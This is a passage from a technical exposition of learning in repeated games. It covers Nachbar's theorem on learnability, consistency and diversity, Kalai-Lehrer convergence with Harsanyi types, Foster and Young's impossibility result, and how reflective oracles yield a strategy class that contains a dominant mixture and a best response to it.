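The same class does contain a best response to each of its members individually. For player 1, "always H" is a best response to "always H", "always T" is a best response to "always T", and any strategy is a best response to the coin-tosser. Nachbar warns against confusing this property, which many classes have, with containing a best response to a prior that spreads its weight over the whole class. Adding the adaptive plans to the class does not help, because the best response to a prior that also covers them is even more complicated.

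### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar first proved a general version of this conflict in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) and strengthened it in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). In the later theorem, each player has a class of strategies, and in many games the two classes cannot satisfy three conditions at once, whatever the players believe.

- **Learnability.** When both players use strategies from their own classes, each comes to forecast the other's next move accurately in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
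- **Consistency.** For every ε above 0, each player's class contains a strategy that comes within ε of the best possible expected payoff, both at the start and after every history that the player considers possible.
- **Diversity.** The classes satisfy a condition that Nachbar calls CS, for caution and symmetry. In the published abstract, Nachbar calls it CSP.

Consistency also applies to later histories because a strategy can be within ε of optimal at the start and still play badly later. Discounting reduces the effect of bad play in distant rounds on the expected payoff at the start, and so does a belief that the histories leading to it are unlikely.

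One of the diversity condition's two parts concerns translations of pure strategies. We can think of a strategy as a program that takes a history and returns an action. A few extra lines could replace every H it returns with T, and every T with H. If one player's class contains a pure strategy, CS requires the other player's class to contain, for each such translation, a strategy that chooses the translated action in all but a vanishing share of rounds when the two play each other. The second strategy does not need to see the first player's move in advance, because it can run the same program on the same history and translate the result.

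The other part concerns strategies that randomise. For some fixed number ξ above 0, every strategy in a class must have a pure companion in the same class that, after every history, chooses an action the original strategy plays with probability above ξ. For example, a strategy that tosses a fair coin each round could have "always H" as its companion, with ξ just below 1/2.

Even a class that contains only "always H" and "always T" satisfies CS. So do the classes that Nachbar defines by a limit on complexity, such as strategies with k rounds of memory, finite automata, or computer programs. The table shows how several classes fare in matching pennies, with a suitable prior for each learnable class.

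| Class for each player | Learnable? | Satisfies CS? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strategies | No | Yes | Yes |
| All computable pure strategies | Yes | Yes | No |
| H with a fixed probability q | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coin-tosser, "always H" and "always T" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coin-tosser only | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium. Any equilibrium gives a learnable and consistent class, because each player expects the other's actual strategy. But learning was supposed to explain how players come to have those correct expectations, and here they are assumed.

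The theorem has two versions for different kinds of game. One applies when neither player has an action that is weakly dominant in the payoff sense, meaning at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. In these games, the three conditions conflict whenever the players are impatient enough.

The other version holds for every discount factor, but it requires each player's pure maxmin payoff to be below the minmax payoff. The pure maxmin is the most a player can guarantee in one round without randomising. The minmax is the player's expected payoff when the opponent chooses probabilities to make it as low as possible and the player, knowing those probabilities, responds as well as possible. In matching pennies, either action could lose, so the pure maxmin is −1. The minmax is 0, which the opponent achieves by tossing a fair coin. Rock-paper-scissors, the battle of the sexes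 and many coordination games also meet the requirement.

### The evil twin

The proof pairs every pure strategy s with an opponent that Nachbar calls its evil twin. By definition, s is not even an approximate best response to any belief that would let a player using s learn to forecast this twin.

In matching pennies, suppose player 1's class contains a strategy s. Its twin is the strategy for player 2 that plays the opposite of what s would play after each history, so s loses every round against it. By CS, player 2's class contains the twin or an equivalent strategy. By learnability, player 1 would learn to forecast the twin's play, with bad forecasts in only a vanishing share of rounds. There would therefore be arbitrarily long runs of accurate forecasts.

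Suppose δ = 0.9 and player 1 gives probability 0.99 to the twin's actual moves over the next ten rounds. If player 1 keeps following s, they expect to lose nearly all of those rounds. Even if they were certain to win every round after that, their expected total would be at most −2.9, while tossing a coin would give 0. So after this history, s earns far less than a best response would.

Player 2 does not have to use the twin. Learnability requires player 1 to give positive probability, before the game, to every history that the twin could produce, including the one at which s goes wrong, so s violates consistency. The same reasoning applies to every other pure strategy in the class.

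For other games that meet the maxmin requirement, the twin plays whichever action minimises player 1's payoff from the action s prescribes. Player 1 then earns at most the pure maxmin in each round. An optimising player, however, always expects an average of at least the minmax, because some action earns that much against any forecast. If the pure maxmin is lower than the minmax, s cannot be a best response once the forecasts become accurate.

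In some games a strategy is its own evil twin. Nachbar gives a version of chicken in which both players earn 0 if they both choose X, and 1 if they both choose Y. If they choose differently, the player who chose X earns 10 and the other earns 9. Two copies of the same pure strategy always choose the same action, so neither player earns more than 1 in any round. The minmax payoff is 5, because either action earns a player 5 on average against an opponent who chooses between X and Y by coin toss.

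This conflicts with a natural rule of rationality, that players should consider it possible for the opponent to use the same strategy that is best for them. If considering a strategy possible means being able to learn to forecast it, no belief in this game satisfies the rule. Every belief has a pure best response, but if the belief let the player learn to forecast an opponent using that same strategy, the strategy would be suboptimal. Nachbar concludes that some naivety about the opponent is unavoidable.

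### Patient and impatient players

A player may forecast the next moves correctly and still accept low payoffs in the hope of higher ones later. The maxmin requirement rules this out in games like matching pennies. It does not apply to the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses stag earns 3 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. A hunter who chooses hare earns 2 if the other chooses stag, and 1 if both choose hare.

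Neither action is weakly dominant in the payoff sense. But a hunter who chooses hare is guaranteed 1, and a hunter whose opponent chooses hare can get at most 1, so the pure maxmin and the minmax are both 1. A hunter who expects 1 in every round may therefore be optimising, depending on what they think would happen if they switched.

This gap closes if player 1 is impatient enough. The twin now chooses the action that gives player 1 the strongest temptation to switch. It hunts stag when s hunts hare, and hare when s hunts stag. Once player 1 can forecast this, switching gains 1 in the current round. Expected changes in later payoffs can outweigh that gain only if they are worth at least 1. Payoffs range from 0 to 3, so these changes are worth at most 3δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 1 when δ is below 1/4.

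It is unclear whether the theorem needs the maxmin requirement when players are patient. Nachbar knows of no game that violates this requirement, has no weakly dominant actions, and still satisfies all three conditions together.

### Strategies that randomise

Randomising can protect a player from expected losses against an evil twin, but it doesn't guarantee optimal play. In matching pennies, for example, a player who tosses a coin has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent. The theorem also covers strategies that randomise.

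An optimising player randomises only between actions that seem equally good. So if a randomising strategy is a best response, every pure strategy that always picks one of its possible actions is also a best response. By CS, the class contains such a pure strategy. By the evil twin argument, this pure strategy is not a best response, so the randomising strategy is not one either.

This step relies on discounting. Suppose a player earns 1 for playing Right and 0 for playing Left in each round, and cares only about the long-run average. Playing Left with probability 2^(−t) after t rounds is optimal, because the average still tends to 1. "Always Left" uses only actions that this strategy might take, yet it averages 0.

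Approximate best responses need more care, because a strategy can come within ε of the best payoff while occasionally making a serious mistake. The 1997 paper left most such cases open. If the conflict had disappeared when players randomised and also settled for approximate best responses, mildly imperfect rationality would have been enough to avoid it.

The 2005 paper closes it with the number ξ. Suppose a strategy comes within ε of the best payoff after every history the player considers possible. If it plays some action with probability above ξ, that action alone can cost at most ε/ξ, since otherwise the strategy's average loss would exceed ε. The pure companion makes such a choice in every round, so its total loss is at most

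(ε/ξ)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = ε / ((1 − δ)ξ).

With δ = 0.9, ξ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.2. We can make the companion's loss as small as we like by choosing a small enough ε. But the evil twin puts a fixed lower limit on the loss of every pure strategy in the class, so for small ε the randomising strategy cannot exist. CS requires the same ξ to work for every history and every strategy in the class. The oracle-based class of Wyeth and colleagues violates this requirement, so the theorem does not apply to it.

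### When the prior hardly matters

The theorem excludes games with an action that is weakly dominant in the payoff sense, and this exclusion is necessary when players are impatient. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the opponent does. A player who always defects earns at least 1 in each later round, and no strategy can earn more than 4, so the future benefit of cooperating now is at most 3δ/(1 − δ). When δ is below 1/4, this is less than 1, and always defecting is a best response to every belief.

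Any class that contains g_0 is then closed. The class of all computable strategies, for example, is learnable, diverse and consistent in this game. The players learn to forecast each other, but they would have defected whatever they believed.

The theorem does not cover patient players in the prisoner's dilemma either, because the pure maxmin and the minmax are both 1. The tit-for-tat example shows that a class can still fail to be closed in that case.

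### Best responses that no program can compute

The theorem implies that in games like matching pennies, if a learnable class of strategies is defined by a limit on complexity, any best response to it exceeds that limit. No finite automaton is a best response to a prior over all finite automata. Nachbar also proves that if the prior is over all computable pure strategies and ε is small enough, no computable strategy comes within ε of the best payoff after every history.

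Restricted classes can exclude the best responses because a prior with positive weight on every computable strategy is uncomputable, so any computable prior must leave out some computable opponents. Yet if a program can compute the prior, another program can come within any ε of a best response by updating the belief approximately and optimising over a long but finite horizon, since discounting makes the rest of the game unimportant. For example, suppose both players are programs that believe they face finite automata. Each can find a good response, but that response is not a finite automaton, so neither prior gives weight to the opponent's actual strategy.

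A player may have no computable best response even when they know exactly which program the opponent uses. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves this for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Zame and Nachbar, 1996) proves it for discounted payoffs in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, the second paper notes, every finite automaton has a best response that is also a finite automaton, though there may be no automaton that can find it.

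A simplified game shows how the opponent can do this. Suppose the player earns 1 whenever the opponent plays H and 0 whenever the opponent plays T, whatever the player does. In round n, the player plays H to say that the nth computer program on some fixed list, run on the input n, stops with output 0, and T to say that it stops with some other output. If the program never stops, either answer is acceptable.

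The opponent starts by playing H. In each round, it also runs the programs from all earlier questions for a few more steps, and if it finds a wrong answer, it switches to T forever. A computer could play this strategy because each round requires only a finite amount of work. A best response also exists. It gives an acceptable answer to every question and earns 1 in every round.

However, no program can give acceptable answers forever. If one could, we could write a second program that takes n, computes the first program's answer to question n, and outputs 1 if that answer is H and 0 if it is T. The second program always stops, and it appears on the list at some number m. The first program's answer to question m is then wrong, because the second program does the opposite of what that answer predicts. So the opponent eventually punishes every computable strategy.

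The programs that output 0 on their own number and those that output something else are recursively inseparable sets, meaning that no program can sort one group from the other without error. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses the same two sets to determine which games contain such opponents when players care about their long-run average payoff. Such an opponent exists exactly when the player can earn more in some round than the opponent could hold them to with a pure action. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but rock-paper-scissors does not, because a player who knows the opponent's program can run it before each round and always win.

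With discounting, a program can still do almost as well as possible against the questioning opponent. Before each answer, it can run the relevant program long enough to avoid any mistake that the opponent would discover within the next 100 rounds. With δ = 0.9, a punishment that starts 100 rounds later reduces the discounted payoff by less than 0.0003. Delaying punishment doesn't help under long-run averages, because permanent punishment lowers the average from 1 to 0 whenever it begins. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a similar result for the prisoner's dilemma by Fortnow and Whang, who found an opponent's strategy that a fast program can carry out, but against which no computable strategy is even approximately optimal in the long run.

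The class of computable strategies fails Nachbar's consistency condition because the prior has to cover the whole class. The fact that some exact best responses are uncomputable does not explain the failure, since in discounted games the condition requires only approximate best responses.

### Should a cautious prior ignore payoffs?

Of the three conditions, Nachbar is most reluctant to give up learnability and consistency, so CS is the one to question. CS groups strategies by complexity, regardless of their payoffs. In chicken, for example, it requires players to allow for an opponent who copies them, even though copying hurts both players badly. Nachbar considers CS a natural benchmark, but accepts that a convincing theory of how people form beliefs would also include payoffs. Under such a theory, a prudent player might hold beliefs that violate CS.

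Excluding strategies that are bad in every circumstance would not be enough. In the 1997 paper, Nachbar notes that this would change nothing in many of the games the theorem covers, including all those with two actions per player, because no strategy in those games is even weakly dominated in the payoff sense. A payoff-based theory would also have to predict what opponents with particular goals are likely to do. Norman's proposal that players need to forecast only optimal play is a step in this direction, but it does not help in matching pennies, where the evil twin wins every round.

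## Does it help to place the prior on payoffs instead of strategies?

A player may find it easier to guess what an opponent wants than how the opponent will play. A firm, for example, can estimate the range of its rival's costs and then work out what prices the rival would set at each cost. John Harsanyi developed this approach in the 1960s. Each player has a type, which describes that player's payoffs and is unknown to the other players. The prior is over types, and each type's strategy is a best response given those payoffs.

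### A grain of truth from a list of types

Suppose each player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma is either patient (δ = 0.9) or impatient (δ = 0), with probability 1/2 each. Players know their own type but not the other's. Suppose also that patient players use the grim trigger g_∞, impatient players always defect, and everyone knows this.

An impatient player can't do better than to defect. A patient player who uses g_∞ earns 30 against a patient opponent and 9 against an impatient one, an average of 19.5. A patient player who opens with defection earns at most 13 and 10 respectively, an average of at most 11.5. Each type is therefore playing a best response to the opponent's strategy, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium.

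Each player's belief puts 1/2 on g_∞ and 1/2 on g_0, so it contains a grain of truth whichever type the opponent is. In any Bayesian equilibrium with countably many types, a player's belief gives the strategy of each opponent type at least that type's probability, and types with probability zero never occur. The log-loss bound therefore holds with the type's probability as the weight.

Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem then applies. As a corollary, they showed that when types are independent and countable, for any ε > 0, play eventually comes within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce in the game where everyone knows everyone's payoffs. The players may never learn those payoffs. For example, in another Bayesian equilibrium, both types always defect. The players then learn nothing about each other's patience, but their play is still what a Nash equilibrium would produce.

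### Can we drop the ε?

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also approach the exact equilibria of the repeated game. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) showed that it need not, using a six-player game in which every player uses a best response and every belief contains a grain of truth. In this game, the true distribution over future play and the distribution from any exact equilibrium are mutually singular, however long the game has run.

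Each player chooses L or R, and in most rounds everyone chooses L. In rare special rounds, players C and D both choose R, but the others wrongly give C a small probability of choosing L. Each of the remaining four players then earns 0 for choosing R. For choosing L, each earns the probability that C chooses L, minus the product of the other three players' "leanings". A player's leaning is their probability of choosing L minus 1/2.

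If the four believe that C chooses L with probability one in a million, each can lean towards L by one in a hundred. Since 0.01³ is one in a million, the two terms cancel, so the four are indifferent and willing to randomise. In an exact equilibrium they would know that C chooses R, so L would earn slightly less than 0 and they could not all lean towards it.

Levy lets the leanings shrink from one special round to the next, for example in proportion to 1/√n. The errors about C, which are the cubes of the leanings, then have a finite sum, so the grain of truth is preserved. But the squares of the leanings have an infinite sum, so one could tell with certainty from the full record of play that the four players were not tossing fair coins. Long stretches of L after each special round stop players from using later rewards or punishments to support other behaviour.

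A version with finitely many types shows that the corollary cannot guarantee exact equilibria either. But forecasting succeeds in both versions, and play still approaches approximate equilibria. Levy notes that the payoffs are finely tuned and leaves open whether such examples exist for two players or for typical payoffs.

### What the players have to know already

A more basic problem is that players with the right prior over types can still expect different equilibria. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma are patient, but one expects the cooperative equilibrium and the other expects everyone to defect. The first player opens by cooperating, a move to which the second gave probability zero, so the second player's beliefs about strategies had no grain of truth.

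A prior over types becomes a prior over strategies only when combined with a rule for how each type plays. Players cannot derive this rule from payoffs alone, because the best strategy for each type depends on what the opponent's types do. *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Nyarko, 1998) points out that Harsanyi's definition of Bayesian equilibrium assumes that players know the rule. If each player has only one possible type, a Bayesian equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, so learning has nothing left to explain. With more types, learning can explain how players come to act almost as if they knew each other's payoffs, but not how they came to agree on what each type would do.

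Jordan makes the same kind of assumption in *Bayesian Learning in Normal Form Games* (a 1990 discussion paper, published as an article in 1991). The players share a prior over payoff functions, which are independent across players. In each round they play a Bayesian equilibrium, observe the result and update. Jordan proved that, with probability 1, the distribution over strategies given what the players have observed converges to the set of Nash equilibria of the one-round game.

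Jordan's theorem does not require the set of types to be countable, but it concerns what someone who has watched the game should expect, averaging over the types that remain possible, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's corollary concerns how the actual types play.

### Payoffs that vary continuously

If a firm's costs could be any number in a range, no single type has positive probability. This is harmless if all types play the same way, as when every type is impatient enough to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. But Levy (2014), in an earlier version of *Limits to Rational Learning*, notes that Kalai and Lehrer's corollary does not hold for type spaces in general.

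Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved a much stronger negative result. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for ice cream, milk shakes, coke and chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. The formal model starts from ordinary matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, and adds a random error to each of the eight payoffs. The errors are drawn once, before the game starts, independently from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.

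The theorem uses strict definitions of rationality and a fairly lenient one of prediction:

- **Rational.** After every history, a player's strategy for the rest of the game maximises expected discounted payoff given that player's forecasts. Coming close to the maximum is not enough.
- **Learns to predict.** The average squared difference between the forecast and true probabilities of the opponent's next move tends to zero. As under Nachbar's lenient standard, a vanishing share of forecasts may be bad.

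The forecasts can come from any prior or any other rule based on the history. They cannot depend on the randomly drawn payoffs, since a player's own payoffs carry no information about the opponent's.

If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to approach Nash equilibrium, even if we ignore a vanishing share of rounds. The result holds for all discount factors below 1 and for any finite two-player zero-sum game whose Nash equilibria all give every action positive probability.

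Nachbar's theorem assumes restrictions on the classes of strategies that players consider, but this theorem does not. It also answers Norman's objection that an opponent may have no reason to play a strategy that defeats the forecast, because both players are optimising and chance picks their payoffs without regard to anyone's forecasting rule.

### Why nobody is indifferent

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose λ = 0.1 and player B, who wins when the coins differ, has these payoffs:

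| | A plays H | A plays T |
|---|---|---|
| B plays H | −0.97 | 1.02 |
| B plays T | 0.99 | −0.96 |

If B forecasts that A will play H with probability p, the two actions are equally good for B only when

−0.97p + 1.02(1 − p) = 0.99p − 0.96(1 − p),

which gives p = 99/197, or about 0.5025. With any other forecast, B has a strict favourite and plays it for certain.

The game has countably many histories, so a given forecasting rule can produce only countably many forecasts. B's point of indifference depends on errors with a continuous distribution, so the probability that it equals one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true for A, so with probability 1 neither player is ever indifferent and neither ever randomises.

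One player therefore loses each round by playing an action that seemed better. The loser must have given the opponent's actual move a probability of at most about 1/2, when that move was certain. With λ = 0.1, the loser's forecast is always wrong by at least 0.475, so the two players' squared errors add up to at least 0.22 in every round, and their average squared errors cannot both tend to zero.

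Jordan used this argument from indifference in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players cannot learn an equilibrium in which they randomise. The argument can fail with countably many types, because a forecast of exactly 99/197 can make a type that has positive probability indifferent.

### Patient players

Foster and Young show that even players who care about the future must randomise. Such players might otherwise follow predictable patterns, each giving up a round now for a reward later, but their opponents would be too tempted to exploit that predictability.

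If both players learned to predict, there would be long stretches in which all their forecasts were accurate. Each player can secure an expected total of almost 0 by tossing a fair coin in every round. Because the errors in the payoffs are small, one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so two players with accurate forecasts cannot both expect to come out well ahead. Each would therefore expect a total close to 0.

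If A were nearly certain to play H in the next round, B would foresee this, win the round, and toss coins from then on. B's expected total would then be about 1, which is a contradiction because it is more than B can expect from an optimal strategy. So both players must randomise throughout the stretch.

A player who randomises in every round of the stretch must be indifferent between playing H throughout it and playing T throughout it, with optimal play afterwards either way. Suppose δ is 0.9, the stretch lasts seven rounds, and the player's payoff from H rises by a small amount x, whatever the opponent does. The value of playing H throughout then rises by about 5.2x during the stretch, while the value of playing T throughout rises by at most 4.8x, all of it afterwards. The forecasts stay the same because they do not depend on the payoffs.

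The difference between the plans therefore always increases with x, so at most one value of x makes it zero. Indifference again has probability zero for each history, and since there are only countably many histories, the probability that it occurs at any of them is also zero. So the assumption that both players learn to predict fails for almost every draw of the payoffs. This shows that bad forecasts remain frequent enough to keep at least one player's average error from vanishing, which is a weaker result than in the short-sighted case, where someone forecasts badly in every round.

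### How much depends on perfect rationality?

The theorem's conclusion need not hold for players who accept tiny losses. If B expects A to toss a fair coin, B earns an average of 0.025 per round by playing H, 0.015 by playing T and 0.02 by tossing a coin. B therefore loses only 0.005 per round by tossing a coin instead of playing H. If both players toss coins and expect each other to do so, their forecasts are exactly right, and neither loses more than λ/2 per round by not optimising. The theorem excludes this case because a perfectly rational player who prefers one action, however slightly, must choose it with certainty.

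The result is also weaker for other games. Foster and Young extend it to any finite game with normally distributed payoff errors, but there they show only that failure has positive probability. Normal errors can be arbitrarily large, so they may turn any game into something close to matching pennies. If the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and the errors are usually small, this change may be extremely unlikely.

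An outside observer can also miss a failure to predict. In matching pennies, players who use fictitious play choose H and T with long-run frequencies that approach the equilibrium probabilities. An observer who recorded only these frequencies would see nothing wrong, although neither player ever plays the equilibrium strategy.

### Predicting the type's average behaviour

The theorem requires each player to predict what the opponent's actual type will do. It is easier to predict the behaviour of the opponent's possible types on average. Nyarko (1998), in *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors*, proved that players can do this even with uncountably many types.

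Nyarko's players may have different priors, but if an event about a player's own type and the path of play has positive true probability, that player's prior must give it positive probability too. An observer who shares one player's prior but doesn't know that player's type can then forecast the whole remaining game. With probability 1, these forecasts converge to the set of forecasts that Nash equilibria of the actual game would justify. Nyarko argues that with uncountably many types we often can't hope for a stronger result.

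If short-sighted players in perturbed matching pennies know how each type plays, as Jordan assumes, the observer's forecast that A will play H approaches 99/197, the probability that makes B indifferent. The forecast is right about A's possible types, because about that share of the types still consistent with the history will play H, but the actual A plays one of the two actions with certainty.

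Nyarko goes further and argues that the "true" strategy is partly a matter of description. Suppose a player forecasts H with probability 1/2 in every round. We can describe the same opponent in several ways that make no difference to anyone's payoffs, beliefs or choices:

| Description of the opponent | True probability of H, given the type | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| One type, who tosses a fair coin in each round | 1/2 | 0 |
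| Many types, whose chance of H in each round is 2/3 or 1/3, as an earlier coin toss decided | 2/3 or 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Many types, each with a fixed sequence of moves from earlier coin tosses | 1 or 0 | 1/2 |

By Kuhn's theorem, all three descriptions give the same distribution over paths of play. Yet prediction succeeds, and Kalai and Lehrer's absolute continuity condition holds, only under the first. Nyarko shows that if every type uses a pure strategy, this condition can hold for almost every draw of types only if a countable set of paths of play has probability one. Nyarko therefore prefers to define equilibrium in terms of beliefs, which are the same under every description, and thinks a change of description can remove Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimisation. Nachbar's *Bayesian learning in repeated games of incomplete information* (2001) had meanwhile extended that conflict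 to games with private payoffs.

The objection about descriptions has little force against Foster and Young. Their types consist only of payoffs, and Nyarko's own rules for redescribing a game do not allow merging types with different payoffs. Even under this simplest description, the players fail to predict each other.

Accurate beliefs about the average type may be enough to explain equilibrium, but they are less useful to a player who wants to predict a particular opponent. Under the last description in the table, a forecast of 1/2 is always correct as an average over types, even when the actual opponent is the type that plays H in every round.

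## How do reflective oracles yield a large class with a dominant element?

In games like matching pennies, none of the classes considered so far lets two optimising players have beliefs that cover each other's actual strategies, unless they start with equilibrium beliefs. A better class would be countable and contain every computable strategy, a dominant element ζ, and a best response to ζ. Two players could then both use ζ as their belief and play this best response. Both strategies would be in the class, so each player's belief would dominate the other's strategy.

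| Class | Countable? | Contains every computable strategy? | Has a dominant element? | Contains a best response to a belief that dominates the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger strategies, in the prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All computable strategies | Yes | Yes | No | Not in matching pennies |
| All strategies | No | Yes | No | There is no such belief |
| Strategies computable with a reflective oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

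The class in the last row comes from giving programs access to an oracle, a device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle alone. The best-known example, a halting oracle, reports whether any given program eventually stops. A program with a halting oracle can compute a mixture over all computable strategies. But such programs can also play strategies that no ordinary program can, and they cannot compute a mixture over this larger class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* notes that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem in 2015 with an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

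### Questions about machines that use the oracle

A probabilistic Turing machine is a program that can toss fair coins. Given a history, it may output H, output T or run forever, so its probabilities of H and T can add up to less than 1.

A query to the oracle names a machine M, a history h and a fraction p, and asks whether M plays H after h with a probability greater than p. The machine M may consult the same oracle while it runs. Write M(H | h) and M(T | h) for the probabilities that M outputs H and T. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle is reflective if every machine and history have a threshold q such that

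M(H | h) ≤ q ≤ 1 − M(T | h),

and the oracle always answers yes when p is below q and always answers no when p is above q. When p equals q, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

If M is certain to stop, the two bounds are equal and q is the true probability of H. With more than two actions, each action has its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to 1.

The oracle's random answers matter for machines that refer to themselves. A program can obtain its own code, so we can write one that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will play H with probability above 1/2, then plays H exactly when the answer is no.

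| Oracle's answer | Machine's move | Probability of H | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | T | 0 | No |
| Always no | H | 1 | Yes |
| Yes half the time | T after yes, H after no | 1/2 | Any |

Only the last row is consistent. If the machine asks about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle must answer yes 30 percent of the time so that the machine plays H with probability exactly 0.7. The contradiction disappears because the machine can do the opposite of each answer but cannot move its own probability off the threshold.

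It is not obvious that one oracle can do this for all machines at once, because its answers affect how the machines behave and their behaviour restricts its answers. The proof treats this as a fixed-point problem. It uses tables that list the probability of a yes answer to each query, along with a threshold for each machine and history. Each table determines which tables are consistent with it, and a reflective oracle is a table that is consistent with itself. Such a table exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. John Nash used the original theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

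### Turning every machine into a strategy

A machine that sometimes runs forever does not define a strategy, because its output probabilities don't add up to 1. The oracle completes the strategy by dividing the missing probability between the actions. Suppose that after some history a machine outputs H with probability 0.3, outputs T with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The threshold q must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If q is 0.4, the completed strategy plays H with probability 0.4 and T with probability 0.6. A different reflective oracle might have a different threshold.

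A program can find q by bisection. It queries the oracle at 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate q to within 1/1024. If a query hits q exactly, the oracle's random answer still leaves q in the interval, because q is an endpoint of both halves. The program never runs the machine it queries about, so the method works whether or not that machine would stop.

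Another program can play the completed strategy by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while narrowing down q. It plays H if the number is below q and T if it is above. With probability 1, this takes finitely many steps.

No program can list exactly the computable strategies, because no program can tell which programs always produce a move. Completion with a reflective oracle solves this problem by turning every program into a proper strategy, so a list of all programs gives a list of the whole class. The class includes every computable strategy, because completion doesn't change the output of a program that is certain to stop.

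### Building the mixture inside the class

The nth machine on the list gets a weight of 2^(−n). To any precision, a program with the oracle can estimate how likely each completed strategy was to make the moves in the history so far, and from that the posterior average of the strategies' next moves. It can then play that average, so the mixture is in the class. The mixture dominates every member, with c equal to that member's weight.

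Wyeth and colleagues prove this for a wider range of weights in their Theorem 20. If the weights favour short programs, as Solomonoff's do, a program may only be able to approximate them from below, and they may add up to less than 1. The posterior average then involves dividing by a sum that the program can only bound from below, so the result might be too large. Their solution is a machine Q that uses its own completed strategy ζ in the denominator. After a history h, Q plays action a with probability

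Σ w(π) π(h) π(a | h) / ζ(h),

where the sum runs over the class. This isn't circular, because ζ(h) depends only on Q's behaviour after shorter histories, and Q can estimate it by querying the oracle about itself.

Completion can only raise the probability of each action, so ζ(a | h) is at least this expression. Multiplying both sides by ζ(h) shows that ζ gives the longer run a probability of at least Σ w(π) π(h) π(a | h). This sum is at least as large as each of its terms, so ζ dominates every π with c = w(π).

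The diagonal argument seems to rule out a large class with a dominant element. A machine can query the oracle on whether ζ gives H a probability above 1/2, then play the action that is less likely under ζ. Its strategy π is in the class, so ζ must dominate it, yet π is certain to play the less likely action whenever ζ's forecast differs from 1/2.

Both facts can be true because π randomises when the forecast is exactly 1/2. Suppose π has a posterior weight of 0.2 and the rest of the mixture gives H a probability of 0.45. If π plays H with probability 0.7, the overall forecast is

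0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.5,

so π is at the threshold and may randomise in just this way. If the rest of the mixture gives H a probability of 0.7 instead, π cannot bring the forecast down to 1/2. It plays T, the forecast is wrong by more than 1/2, and the posterior weight of π rises from 0.2 to 0.45. A larger weight makes it easier to reach 1/2 in later rounds.

Domination limits how often such errors can occur. If π starts with a weight of 1/1000, the expected sum of squared errors is at most 3.45. Each round in which the forecast differs from 1/2 produces an error above 1/2, which adds more than 1/4 to the sum, so the expected number of these rounds is less than 14. After the last of them, the opponent built to defeat the forecast behaves more and more like a fair coin.

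### Breaking ties

The class must also contain a best response to ζ. Given any history, a program with the oracle can estimate the expected discounted payoff of each action, assuming optimal play afterwards. It considers all plans up to a distant horizon and ignores later payoffs, which discounting makes negligible.

However, estimates alone cannot settle an exact tie, the same difficulty that Hutter's proof avoided by allowing a margin of error. The theorem for this step, Theorem 18, lets the oracle decide instead. Scale payoffs so that the value V of each action lies between 0 and 1, and construct a machine that outputs H with probability

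(V(H) − V(T) + 1) / 2.

The player asks whether this probability is above 1/2 and plays H if the answer is yes and T if no. With values of 0.62 and 0.58, for example, the probability is 0.52, so the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs.

The result is an exact best response rather than an ε-best response. The theorem covers any opponent or environment, including ζ, whose probabilities a program with the oracle can estimate. A pure best response also exists, as it does for every belief, but Leike and colleagues point out that it typically lies outside the class.

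### What happens in matching pennies

If every player uses ζ as a belief about each opponent and plays a best response from the class, then ζ dominates every strategy actually played, so Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem applies. The result is Theorem 21 of Wyeth and colleagues, which states that in any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs, with probability 1, for every ε above 0, play eventually comes within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce.

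In matching pennies, this means that players who care little about the future end up tossing nearly fair coins. This may be surprising, because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, and neither player initially expects the other to. We can see how it happens when δ = 0.

Domination ensures that both players' forecasts become accurate, so with probability 1, every forecast after some time is wrong by less than 1/2. Suppose that after this time player 1, who wins if the actions match, thinks player 2 is more likely to play H than T. Player 1 then plays H for certain. Player 2's forecast of that move is wrong by less than 1/2, so player 2 considers H more likely and plays T for certain. But player 1 gave T a probability below 1/2, so player 1's forecast is wrong by more than 1/2, which contradicts the bound on forecast errors.

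The same reasoning rules out every other case in which either player prefers one action. From that time on, both forecasts must therefore be exactly 1/2 in every round. Both players are then indifferent, so the oracle's answers determine their actions. Those answers must approach equal odds, because otherwise the forecasts would not be accurate.

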